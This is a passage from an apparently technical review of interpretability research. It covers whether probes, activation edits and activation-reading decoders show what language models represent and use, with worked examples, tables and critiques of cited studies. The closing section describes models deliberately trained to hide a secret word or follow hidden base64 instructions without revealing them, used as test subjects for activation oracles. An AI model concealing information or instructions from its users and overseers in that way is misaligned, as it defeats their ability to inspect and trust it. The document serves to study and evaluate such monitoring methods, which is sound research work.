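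The probes did best at predicting when Qwen3 32B would stop reasoning, with AUROCs above 0.90 even when trained on other subjects. For this task, the in-distribution and out-of-distribution probes shared a test set and differed only in their training data. This design is better than the usual one because a gap between the probes' scores can't be due to one test set being harder.

Several of the failures described above also occurred in other tasks. In the task about user preferences, a linear probe scored 0.81 on moral dilemmas but fell to about chance when the model had to judge whether online comments were sarcastic. AUROC fell less, so much of the drop came from thresholds that did not transfer. In another task, probes predicted how undecided the model was between possible answers. The attention probe's R² fell from 0.42 to a median of −0.88 on four new datasets. Some of these datasets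 had far more undecided cases than others, so the probe's predictions were probably on the wrong scale.

When the task was to detect whether the model had deferred to a hint from "a Stanford professor", the attention probe scored 0.60 in distribution and 0.67 out of distribution, while the word-count classifier fell from 0.65 to 0.40. The probe probably picked up something that word counts missed. The word-count classifier showed no skill at detecting unusual answers, scoring 0.246 in distribution and 0.241 out of distribution, even though it was the most stable method on that task and kept 98% of its score.

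The task about user preferences also shows that a correlate can survive a change of topic. Models were more likely to defer to the user when they were undecided. A baseline that measured only how undecided the model was predicted deference on the new topic, sarcasm, with an AUROC of 0.83. Good transfer from moral dilemmas to sarcasm would therefore not have shown that a probe detected deference itself.

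### A procedure for the film-review probe

Suppose a sentiment probe labels 90% of held-out film reviews correctly, and a researcher wants to know what the probe detects. The following steps would take a few days.

1. List the rivals. For film reviews these include pleasant words, the popularity of the film, the length of the review and a rating written in the text, such as "8/10".
2. Split the data by film, choose the layer and other settings on the training films, and delete written ratings. Train a word-count classifier on the same reviews and put it through every later test as well.
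3. Collect at least five other sources, such as reviews of restaurants, books and phones, product complaints, and letters to a newspaper. Leave out each in turn, report every score, and calculate the confidence interval from the number of sources.
4. Write reviews in which pleasant words and a favourable opinion do not go together, such as "A gifted cast and gorgeous sets, all wasted." Include equal numbers of all four combinations of word tone and opinion.
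5. Make minimal pairs that change only the opinion, which should move the score a lot, and others that change only a cue, which should hardly move it. "I will watch it again" and "I won't watch it again" change the opinion. "Great plot" and "I loved the plot" change only the wording.
6. Add opinions expressed in less direct ways, such as "I checked my watch four times." Have two people label them without seeing the probe's scores.
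7. Include a test that the probe ought to fail. Neutral plot summaries with happy and sad endings contain no opinion of the film, so an opinion probe shouldn't separate them.
8. Fix the threshold, then test the probe on an unfiltered sample of the text it will be used on, with the natural share of positive reviews.
9. Repeat the main tests on a second model, with a probe trained on that model.

Suppose the probe has an AUROC of 0.95 on new films and about 0.90 on the other sources, but only 0.60 on the reviews from step 4. The word-count classifier gets 0.93, 0.86 and 0.52. The researcher can say that sentiment is recoverable from several kinds of review. But the claim that the probe detects opinion as distinct from pleasant words has little support, because its AUROC falls most of the way to chance when the opinion and the words don't match.

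The researcher could next train a fresh probe on half of the reviews from step 4 and test it on the other half, with no films or templates shared between the halves. If it reaches 0.92 while a new word-count classifier stays near 0.5, the activations probably contain a better signal that the first probe missed. The researcher could then add such reviews to the training data and test the new probe on restaurant reviews that also separate opinion from pleasant words. If the fresh probe gets only 0.62, the reviews may be too ambiguous, the layer may be wrong, or the model may not represent the opinion in a form that a linear probe can read. The researcher could quickly check for ambiguity by asking a few people to label the reviews.

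## Does the model use the information a probe recovers?

Models sometimes use the information a probe recovers, but the probe's accuracy doesn't show whether they do, because a model's later layers may not use information that a probe can extract from the activations. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's output changes.

### Information that the task did not need

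Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models on data chosen so that one property was useless for the task. The task was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. From a standard collection of 392,702 training pairs, they kept only the 69,652 whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help a model choose between the answers. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of model on an equal number of ordinary pairs. They repeated this with pairs whose subjects were all singular, and with pairs whose objects were all singular.

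They then trained a probe for each property on separate sentences in which that property did vary. The results below are for one of their four models, a recurrent network (an older design than the transformer). Guessing would score 50%.

| Property | Probe accuracy, property varied in training | Probe accuracy, property held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
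| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Across all four models, the two accuracies differed by at most 2.6 points. Much of the information came from the ready-made word vectors that the models started with. When the recurrent network started from random word vectors instead, the accuracy of a probe for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Even then, whether tense had varied in training made almost no difference to the probe's accuracy.

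An artificial task gave the same result. Each pair of "sentences" was two strings of the letters a and b, and the second followed from the first if both began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a c into half of the strings at random, which did not affect the answer. A probe still detected the c well above chance. Giving the model smaller internal vectors lowered the probe's accuracy but not the model's, so a large network may keep useless information partly because it has room for it.

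A model trained on ordinary pairs may use tense, but these results show that the probe's accuracy would be about the same if it didn't. For a general language model, the question has to be whether it uses the information for a particular behaviour, because almost any property of a text helps to predict some word.

### Removing, adding and swapping

Suppose a probe has found a direction for sentiment, and let v be that direction scaled to length 1. To remove it from an activation vector h, researchers subtract the part of h that lies along v:

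h′ = h − (h·v)v

For example, let v = (0.6, 0.8) and let a positive review have h = (5, 5). Then h·v = 3 + 4 = 7, and the part of h along v is 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6). Subtracting it leaves h′ = (0.8, −0.6), and the new score is h′·v = 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Removing the part along v gives every review a score of 0, so a probe along v can no longer tell reviews apart. The part at right angles to v doesn't change.

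Researchers can also add the direction, with h′ = h + αv, where α sets the size of the push. Or they can swap values between two inputs. Suppose a negative review has the vector (−5, 0), with a score of −3. Giving the positive review that score means moving it by −10 along v, from (5, 5) to (−1, −3). A swap can also replace the whole vector. (Some text decoders allow a further variant, in which researchers edit the written description and convert it back into activations.)

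If the model relies on this direction to complete "Overall, the film was", removing it should make the completion depend less on the review, and the swap should turn praise into criticism. The two tests can give different results, because removal may have no effect if the model stores a second copy of the information elsewhere or if later layers recompute it.

### Removing grammar from BERT

Removing one direction is rarely enough, because a new probe can often find the property along another. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (*Amnesic Probing*, 2020) therefore trained a probe, removed its directions, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until a probe did barely better than always guessing the most common label. They applied the method to BERT's final vectors for six grammatical properties, then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Before any removal,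 BERT was right 94% of the time, because the word was visible in the input.

Damaging a vector can hurt predictions whatever the damage removes. As a control, Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | Directions removed, of 768 | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
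| Grammatical relation | 76% (11%) | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 90% (13%) | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92% (32%) | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Type of named entity | 94% (86%) | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% (59%) | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 83% (59%) | 22 | 94% | 94% |

Probes recovered phrase boundaries quite well, but removing that information did not harm the model's performance. Removing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags lowered performance by 32 points, and random damage explains only about 4 of those points. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with the effect of removal (p = 0.87), though six is a very small sample.

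The result for grammatical relations is weak evidence that the model uses this information. Removing 738 of 768 directions destroys nearly all the information, and removing random directions did almost as much harm. In a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the damaged model as extra input and retrained its last step. Word accuracy returned to 97% for the 12 part-of-speech tags but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so the removal had taken out other information as well.

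The errors also give some idea of what BERT used the tags for. When the word to be predicted was hidden, removing the 12 tags cut accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In the sentences the researchers inspected, BERT predicted "rotate" in place of "and", and "say" in place of "of".

BERT may still use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, even though it did not use them in the final vectors. When the word was hidden, removing phrase boundaries from the middle layers made BERT's predictions somewhat worse. Removing part of speech in the same setting had the largest effect around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes recovered the tags accurately only towards the last layers. Choosing the layer with the best probe score is therefore a poor way to find where the model uses a property.

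### A case where probe and intervention agree

The Othello model is a much clearer success. *Emergent World Representations* describes training it on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, although it had never been shown a board. Nonlinear probes recovered the board from its activations, and the researchers then tested whether the model used this information. They picked a disc and, at several layers in turn, adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output changed to the other colour.

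If a position had eight legal moves after the change, for example, the researchers compared these with the model's top eight predictions and counted both the missing moves and the wrong ones. The predictions had an average of 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it when judged against the altered board. The edit worked equally well on boards that no legal game can produce (2.59 errors without it and 0.06 with it), so the model could not have been recalling similar games.

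The model represents discs as "mine" or "yours", not as black or white, so a linear probe could find this board only with the first pair of labels. Those labels also made the intervention simpler. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg changed a disc's owner by adding a single direction at each layer, which cut the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. No fixed direction for "black" would have worked, because turning a disc black requires pushing towards "mine" on black's turns and towards "yours" on white's. A researcher who tried only the black and white labels might have concluded that the model had no usable board.

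Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of the game, the model often had all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the one where the probe first recovered the full board. Late in a game most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Changing a disc still changed the predictions in late positions, where errors fell from 1.99 to 0.11, so the model apparently uses the board even when it may not need it.

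The Othello result depends on the training data and seems to depend less on the architecture. A model trained on about 112,000 games between people made illegal predictions 5% of the time, and the best nonlinear probe misclassified 9.4% of squares, compared with 1.7% for the original model, which was trained on random games. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) covers seven language models and reports up to 99% accuracy in matching their features to the board without labels, with similar features across models. But these results come from probing methods, so they are better evidence that the board can be recovered from many models than that they all use it. Othello is also unusually convenient to study because a short program can compute the true board after every move, whereas no program can compute the true answer for sentiment or deception.

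### Removing the wrong thing

The reliability of an intervention along a probe's direction depends on how well that direction isolates the property being probed. Kumar and colleagues proved that a probe can give weight to a correlated feature even when the property alone would classify every example correctly, and they showed how this affects attempts to remove the property.

Suppose a model represents each of four reviews as a vector of two numbers, the first for opinion and the second for formality. A max-margin probe for opinion weights the two numbers equally, so its direction is v = (0.71, 0.71). Suppose also that the model's next step uses only the second number, and produces formal text if it is positive and informal text if it is negative.

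| Review | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, formal | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Positive, informal | (3, −1) | (2, −2) |
| Negative, informal | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Negative, formal | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) |

Before the removal, the model chooses the right style for all four reviews. Afterwards, it has no information about which style to choose for two of them. A researcher who saw this damage would wrongly conclude that the model had been using the opinion. The removal also fails to erase the opinion completely, since the first number still indicates it in the other two reviews.

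Neither of the controls in amnesic probing would reliably catch this mistake. In a representation with hundreds of dimensions, removing one random direction would do almost no damage, so the damage from removing v would look specific. Giving the model the opinion back and retraining its last step would also repair it, because (0, 0) together with a positive opinion identifies the formal review.

Kumar and colleagues found the same problem in real text. They trained classifiers to detect contradictions between sentences, using only examples with the same value for negation (the presence of words such as "nobody" and "never"), so the classifiers had no reason to rely on it. They then applied the repeated removal method to negation. Whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for removal, the classifier ended up guessing at random, and someone using amnesic probing would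 have concluded that it relied on negation. Without the correlation, the classifier did not collapse, which is a good reason to balance the data before fitting the probe. Balancing isn't a complete safeguard, though, because on an artificial dataset, enough rounds of removal destroyed the classifier even without a correlation.

Elazar and colleagues warned that their probes could rely on correlated features, and that their method removes only what a linear classifier can read. Removing correlated features along with the target property should make any loss in performance larger. Their finding that removing phrase boundaries caused no loss is therefore more secure than their findings that removing other properties did.

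### Unrealistic activations and narrow tests

Edited activations may also be unlike any that the model produces on its own. In the swap above, the vector (−1, −3) combines one review's sentiment with everything else about another, and perhaps no real review has that combination. Later layers may respond to such a vector differently from how they normally work, and a large enough edit can change almost any output.

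Replacing a whole component's activations with those from a second real input avoids part of this problem, because the component then takes only values it can actually take. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), bases its tests on such swaps. What these tests measure depends heavily on the second input. For example, one task is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". If the second input replaces a name with a random one, the test measures whether the model prefers the right name to a random name, rather than whether it can produce the right name.

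Causal effects can also fail to generalise across datasets. When Tigges and colleagues swapped sentiment directions, the intervention usually worked on made-up reviews but seldom on real ones. Marks and Tegmark tested shifts along truth directions on one narrow task. A study that tests its probe on five datasets but its intervention on one has shown that the model uses the information in only one of the five.

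### What the benchmark measures

Part of *MIB* tests how well a method can locate a causal variable, which is a quantity in a researcher's account of how the model does a task. For example, the account might be that the model first works out the position of the right answer to a multiple-choice question and then looks up the letter there. A method has to specify a place in the model and a featurizer, which is a way of splitting the activations there into parts. The test takes two questions whose right answers are in different positions and swaps only the part of the activations that supposedly holds the position. If the account and the method are right, the model should choose the letter at the other question's position.

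A stricter test than probe accuracy is to change the model's activations and check whether its output changes as predicted. The best method on this test was distributed alignment search, which uses supervision to find which parts of the activations to change. Features from sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features without labels, did no better than the raw activation values.

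A later competition used the same benchmark, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial gains from nonlinear methods. These gains need the same caution as a nonlinear probe's accuracy, since a flexible featurizer may do some of the computation itself. The benchmark also requires researchers to specify the variable in advance. They can do this for arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, but nobody has an account of deception precise enough to test this way.

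### When does recoverable information count as a representation?

Neuroscientists have had a similar debate about reading information from brain scans. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) argue against what they call the decoder's dictum, the inference that if researchers can decode information from patterns of brain activity, this is strong evidence of what those patterns represent. A simulation in *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* gives one reason to doubt the dictum. The numbers in the simulation were stored in binary, but a method based on their decimal digits still decoded them, because each system translates into the other. Following the dictum would have suggested, wrongly, that the numbers were stored in decimal.

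For language models, Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that activations represent a property in a given task:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property, which a successful probe can establish.
- **Use:** the model uses that information to do the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations can get the property wrong.

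To test whether the model uses information about a property, Harding would reduce that information, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether the model does the task worse. Nobody knows how the later layers extract the information, so she uses probes as stand-ins for those layers and requires the edit to make every plausible probe less certain. If the rest of the model is linear, for example, only linear probes are plausible. Harding regards deciding which probes to include as an open problem. Leaving everything else unchanged is just as hard, because the same activations carry information about many properties, as the formality example showed.

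Misrepresentation matters because a representation should help to explain mistakes. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a small network that judges whether two pairs of objects match. If part of the network treats two different objects as the same, that can explain a wrong answer. The Othello edits come close to meeting all three criteria. Probes recover the board from the model's activations, editing those activations changes the model's moves, and the new moves suit the edited board rather than the actual one. Mistakes that the model makes without any editing would be better evidence, for instance if its rare illegal moves were legal on the board that the probe recovered.

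*Use and usability* (2026) distinguishes several senses of representation, including a weaker one that requires only that the information be in a usable format, such as one that a linear decoder can read. In this sense, the errors of the best linear decoder can count as misrepresentations. But the paper adds that information that never reaches the rest of the system does not help explain behaviour.

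The main reply to Harding, in *Representation in large language models* (2025), is that the words "in a given task" make claims about representation less general, and so less useful as explanations. The paper also drops the misrepresentation criterion, on the grounds that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. Herrmann and Levinstein also consider that criterion redundant for their purposes, though they keep a version of the use criterion.

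A claim that a model uses sentiment should name the layer, the behaviour and the kind of text on which someone has tested it. This makes the claim less general, but the experiments give good reason to limit it. BERT's middle layers used phrase boundaries, but its last step didn't, even though its final vectors carried them. The sentiment direction worked much better on made-up reviews than on real ones.

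## Do decoders that answer in words read the activations or rebuild the prompt?

Decoders that answer in words read the activations, but they may recover little more than the prompt from them. They can then answer from their own knowledge. On the usual benchmarks, a model given only the prompt's text scores as well as the best decoder. When only the target model had learned the facts, an early trained decoder recovered almost none of them, and a later kind of decoder recovered a modest share.

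### How the decoders work

The simplest method needs no training. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) runs a model on a text that mentions, say, the United States, and stores the activation at "States". It then runs a second prompt, "The largest city in x", and at some layer replaces the activation at "x" with the stored one. The model then writes up to 20 tokens, and the answer counts as correct if they include "New York City".

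The second run can access the first text only through the inserted vector, but Ghandeharioun and colleagues note that the layers after the insertion can add information of their own. A correct answer therefore shows that the model can get from the vector to the fact, not that the vector contains it. For example, they inserted activations from the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales". Vectors from the first two layers produced "Country in the United Kingdom", and the vector from layer 6 produced a description of Diana with her years of birth and death. The layer 6 vector clearly identified her, but the later layers could have supplied the years.

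Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) train the decoder in *LatentQA*. They give the target model an instruction such as "Imagine you are a pirate", followed by a question such as "What color is the sky?", and record its activations at layer 15. Another language model writes questions and answers about how the assistant will behave. The decoder starts as a copy of the target model, receives the activations at its lowest layer, and learns to give the written answers. Some of the 16,732 training examples omit the instruction's activations, because the decoder could "cheat" by reading the instruction's words from them. The activations of the later question still carry some information about the pirate, because attention copies it forward.

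Activation oracles extend this method. The oracle's prompt gives the layer number, one "?" for each activation, and a question. After the oracle's second layer, Karvonen and colleagues add each activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the matching "?":

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

‖h‖ is the length of the vector h. If h = (3, 4), its length is 5. If v = (0, 20), then v/‖v‖ = (0, 1), so h′ = (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). A v of (0, 2) would give the same result, because the formula keeps only the direction of v. Discarding the length of v puts activations from different layers on the same scale. Karvonen and colleagues add the vector to h because replacing h, as LatentQA does, made the activations at the placeholders grow 100,000-fold during training.

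They train oracles on about a million examples, or 65 million tokens:

| Training data | Examples | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the system prompt, from LatentQA | 64,000 | What is the assistant's tone? |
| Seven classification datasets | 336,000 | Is this statement true? |
| Prediction of nearby text | 600,000 | What are the ten tokens before this? |

In half of the examples in the last row, the oracle must produce the text that came before the activations, so these examples directly train it to rebuild the prompt. In the classification data, Karvonen and colleagues gave the oracle a single activation two thirds of the time, because with the whole sequence it could solve many of those tasks by rebuilding the text.

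### Other sources of a correct answer

Suppose the target model reads "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin" and we ask a decoder for the official currency. If the decoder answers correctly, the target model may have recalled the New Zealand dollar while reading, and the decoder may have found this in the activations. Or the decoder may have recovered the words "New Zealand" and recalled the currency from its own knowledge. Answering from recovered text is called text inversion. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls it "the usual objection" to methods that read activations in natural language.

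*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a LatentQA decoder gave New Zealand's official currency as "the New Zealand fifty-cent coin", which looks like a piece of the prompt. The decoder answered with the dollar when asked for the "monetary unit", and with the shekel when the question included the claim that the currency must be the shekel.

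A decoder's answer can also come from its own knowledge and reasoning. An Anthropic post on activation oracles gives the example of a target model that represents several facts about a user but has not inferred that the user is Irish. The oracle could infer this itself, and its answer would then wrongly suggest that the target model had done so.

Li and colleagues call information privileged if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internals but not by prompting the model. Anyone who can run the target model on the text can get its activations, so a useful test compares the decoder with a reader who has the text but not the target model's weights. Such a reader can know New Zealand's currency but not a fact that only the target model has learned.

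A decoder can also be useful when everything it reveals was already in the target model's input. Pan and colleagues used a hidden system prompt to tell a model to pretend to be one of 25 scientists, then gave the decoder only the activations of the user's messages. The decoder identified the scientist 92% of the time, 18.7 percentage points more often than GPT-4, which read the conversation without the system prompt. However, the target model had read the scientist's name in the system prompt.

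### A model with only the text does as well

The standard benchmark asks for facts about something mentioned in a text, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. Ghandeharioun and colleagues found that their decoder beat a linear probe on six of twelve such tasks. It named a company's chief executive 48% of the time, compared with 5% for the probe. However, the probe could output only names from its training data, and half of the tasks had fewer than 40 examples, while the decoder could draw on everything the model had learned. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also kept only the facts that the model produced when prompted in words, so the same model given only the text would have scored close to 100%.

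Pan and colleagues reported an average accuracy of 70% on six of these tasks, compared with 38% for linear probes. They copied the probe figures from the earlier paper, where the probes read GPT-J, an older model, while their own decoder read Llama 3 8B. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about decoders versus probes. They also argued that the decoder could not have done so well if it were hallucinating. That doesn't follow if the decoder could have recovered the subject from the activations and recalled the fact from its own knowledge. They did not compare the decoder with a model given only the text.

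Li and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B as both the target model and the decoder. As a baseline, they also gave it the text and the question without any activations.

| Task | Items | LatentQA | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 128 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Country a food comes from | 36 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Athlete's position | 1,344 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
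| Athlete's sport | 1,088 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Company behind a product | 864 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Constellation of a star | 176 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Average of the six tasks | | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

With Ministral 8B, the averages were 0.61 for LatentQA, 0.27 for Patchscopes and 0.68 for text only. The scoring for Patchscopes is lenient, because an answer counts as correct if it appears after insertion at any of the model's 32 layers. With one source layer and one insertion layer, the average for Llama was only about 0.1. The method was also unstable. Its average for Llama rose from 0.38 to 0.49 when Li and colleagues ran the test one item after another instead of on several processors at once.

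The tie between LatentQA and the text-only model shows that this benchmark can't separate the explanations. It does not show that the decoder ignores the activations. The decoder's question is "The official currency of x", which does not name the country, so a decoder that ignored the activations could not have scored 0.79. When Li and colleagues trained a Ministral decoder to read Llama's activations, it scored no more than 0.20 on any task, although Ministral did well from the text. Given a sentence about paella, it said that the dish came from Japan. (They acknowledge that better training might have helped.)

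The tie doesn't show that the decoder merely rebuilt the text, either. Li and colleagues expected a decoder with privileged information to beat the text-only model. But that model is a copy of the target model and contains the same facts, so a decoder that read the target model's knowledge perfectly would also roughly tie with the text-only model. When tasks are weighted by their number of items, the decoder was slightly ahead, at 0.71 against 0.66. This lead may come from the format, because an answer counted only if it appeared in the first 20 tokens, and the text-only model tended to give long answers.

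### Rebuilding the prompt on purpose

Li and colleagues also tested whether text inversion could produce such scores. They trained a separate model, the inverter, on 8.8 million web passages to reproduce a text from its layer-15 activations. They then gave the rebuilt text and the question to an ordinary Llama model, which received no activations.

When given the activations of every token, the inverter reproduced the text almost perfectly. It scored 95 on BLEU, which measures overlap with the original wording from 0 to 100. Llama's answers from the rebuilt text scored 0.64 on average, the same as the LatentQA decoder's.

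With a single activation, the best inverter scored 13. It recovered the kind of sentence but often changed the details. For example, it changed a US release date from May 2, 2003 to September 23, 2003, and replaced Pizza Hut Park with the Emirates Stadium. Answers based on these imperfect texts still averaged about 0.3, not far below the 0.38 that Patchscopes reached with 32 tries per question.

Text inversion is therefore enough to explain the LatentQA score. The decoder may not work this way, though, since it was trained on 16,732 examples, while the inverter was trained on 8.8 million passages.

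*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses inversion, in which one model rebuilds the text from the activations. A second model, given only the rebuilt text, then answers questions. This lets a researcher see what the first model recovered before any question can influence the result. The second model can still add its own knowledge, but the researcher can compare its answer with the rebuilt text.

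### Facts about invented people

A better test needs facts that the target model has learned and the decoder hasn't. Li and colleagues invented 72 people with six attributes each, such as a country and a favourite sport. They generated 250 biographies and 250 interviews per person and fine-tuned target models on them. They gave the target model the prompt "My name is" followed by a name. The decoder, which had not been trained on the biographies, had to give the person's attributes. The table shows averages over the six attributes for Llama.

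| Version | Example | LatentQA | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Mohammad Aziz, Pakistan, cricket | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz, France, skiing | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Fictional | Gravos Brixuna, Veloria, Zephyrball | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Most of the Patchscopes score in the middle row comes from sports and board games, which have few common answers. A text-only model with 32 tries scored 0.19 on both, and Patchscopes scored 0.24 and 0.27, so much of that score is probably lucky guessing.

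The most direct evidence comes from the shuffled version. Li and colleagues ran the LatentQA decoder on activations from the target model that had learned the shuffled facts, then scored its answers against both the shuffled and the original facts. The decoder gave the country the target model had learned only 3% of the time, and the plausible country from the original version 94% of the time. It had evidently recovered the person's name and guessed the nationality from it.

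The zeros for fictional people are harder to interpret. The target model had learned the facts fairly well, correctly completing 50% to 92% of sentences about these people, depending on the attribute. But "My name is Gravos Brixuna" doesn't mention a favourite sport, so the model may not have recalled it at that point. The decoder also had to produce words like "Zephyrball", which it had never seen. It would still have scored zero if it had recovered only that the sport was some unfamiliar ball game.

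Another result suggests that a decoder can sometimes report information that only the target model has learned. Li and colleagues gave the target model a person's shuffled attributes, ending with "Their name is", and asked a decoder for the name. The decoder had learned only the original facts. Using activations from the last two layers, it gave part of the correct name 14% of the time, but never the full name. When the target model had also learned only the original facts, the decoder never gave even part of the correct name. Li and colleagues attribute the 14% to the choice of prompt and to the two models' shared parameters. This test was probably also easier because the target model was about to output the name.

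### Teaching the decoder the same facts

Li and colleagues next taught the decoder some of the facts that the target model had learned. They made a larger dataset of 200 fictional people, with at most ten possible answers per attribute. The target model learned about all 200 people, while the decoder learned about 160 before its LatentQA training. The tests used the other 40. For comparison, they trained a linear probe on the target model's activations for the 160 people. They also tried the decoders on a Llama model that had never learned any of these facts.

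| Average accuracy over six attributes | Patchscopes | LatentQA | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model learned the facts | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Target model never learned them | 0.37 | 0.27 | – |

The second row is strong evidence against assuming that a decoder's answers show the target model's knowledge. A decoder that reported only that knowledge should have scored zero there, but both decoders did about as well as before. Their correct answers must have come from their own knowledge or from guessing. Li and colleagues describe the names in the second row's test as part of the decoder's knowledge, so the two rows may not cover the same people.

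Li and colleagues take the first row to suggest that a decoder may need the same knowledge as the target model. But this decoder had learned which answers were possible, without learning about the 40 people in the test. Guessing among ten equally common answers would be right 10% of the time. If one answer were correct for a fifth of the people, always giving it would be right 20% of the time. With 40 people, a score of 25% has a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 40%, so it would be hard to rule out that the decoder was just giving the most common answer. Guessing would score even higher for Patchscopes because it gets 32 tries, and naming four of ten equally common answers across those tries would give 40%.

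The probe had only about 16 training examples per answer, so its low score doesn't show whether the facts were in the activations. For countries, the target model was right only 20% of the time when Li and colleagues checked its knowledge, so there may have been little for any method to recover.

### Activation oracles and the shuffled biographies

Karvonen and colleagues tested activation oracles on their own version of the dataset, because the original wasn't public. They used only shuffled facts, so the oracle didn't have to produce invented words. They trained each oracle on activations from the original model, then applied it to a copy fine-tuned on the biographies.

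| | Li and colleagues | Karvonen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 72 | 100 |
| Target models | Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B | Qwen3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Haiku 3.5 |
| Decoder training | 16,732 examples | About 1 million examples |
| Accuracy on shuffled facts | 4% (Llama, LatentQA) | About 14% (open models), 35% (Claude) |
| Accuracy on fictional facts | 0% | – |

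These results don't contradict each other. The zeros came from the fictional version, which Karvonen and colleagues did not use. On shuffled facts, their oracles did better than the LatentQA decoder. Broader training is a likely reason, because accuracy on the open models rose as more kinds of training data were added, though the added data made no clear difference for Claude. The two papers also used different target models and fine-tuning.

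Some of the 14% could come from guessing. Shuffling breaks the link between a name and an attribute but doesn't change how common each answer is. If football were the favourite sport of 15 of the 100 people, always answering "football" would score 15% on that question. Many answers belonged to only three to five people, so guessing would do much worse on most attributes. Claude's 35% would be hard to reach by guessing. Karvonen and colleagues compared their oracles with the same models before oracle training, which scored about 5%. But an untrained decoder may not give a short, sensible answer, so it may score below a good guesser. A better baseline would be the trained oracle reading a model that never learned the biographies.

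It is also unclear how high the scores could have been. The fine-tuned models answered more than 80% of open questions about the people correctly, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the facts may not be robustly represented in the activations. Another possibility is that the models were biased towards one answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) reports such a bias in oracles based on Qwen, which often answered "No" whatever the question. On a test for sycophancy, the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50 but its AUROC was 0.83.

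### Questions that the text does not answer

Bauer and colleagues argue that LatentQA's questions do little to train a decoder beyond text inversion, and may even train it to guess. They therefore had a language model write new training questions from the target model's written reasoning. The language model split each piece of reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations.

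Replacing the LatentQA questions with these raised the oracle's score on the new benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. Adding other changes, such as reading five neighbouring layers, raised it to 0.435. The benchmark was also designed to resist text inversion, but a question that is hard to answer from the text may still be answerable, so each task still needs a text-only baseline.

One of their tasks has such a baseline. The oracle had to explain why Qwen3 8B was about to backtrack in its reasoning, and Qwen3 8B answered the same question from the full text. The original oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation. With the last 50, it averaged 2.10 and beat the text-only model. This is some evidence that the oracle got information from the activations that the text-only model did not get from the text. But the oracle was trained to answer questions and the text-only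 model was not, so a fairer comparison would train both on the same questions, one with activations and the other with text.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) still cites Li and colleagues' findings as a problem for existing benchmarks. Li and colleagues suggest avoiding much of this problem by testing with questions that the target model and the decoder answer differently. If the decoder switches to the target model's answer when it receives the activations, the change is hard to explain by the text or the decoder's own knowledge.

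## What do text decoders recover when the prompt does not give the answer?

Text decoders can recover some information that a reader could not get from the prompt, such as a secret word that a model learned in training and never writes. They are much less reliable about a model's state at a particular moment. In one test, a model saw different information followed by identical words. An activation oracle that read the activations from those words gave the same answer in 53 of 54 cases, even though the earlier information differed.

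### Models trained to keep a secret

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models that Cywiński and colleagues had trained to withhold information. In a guessing game, each of twenty versions of Gemma 2 9B gives hints about one secret word, such as "moon", but never writes it. Other versions of Gemma answer as though the user were a particular gender, but write that they don't know it. A version of Llama 3.3 70B receives an extra instruction in base64, which encodes text as letters and digits, and follows the instruction without revealing it.

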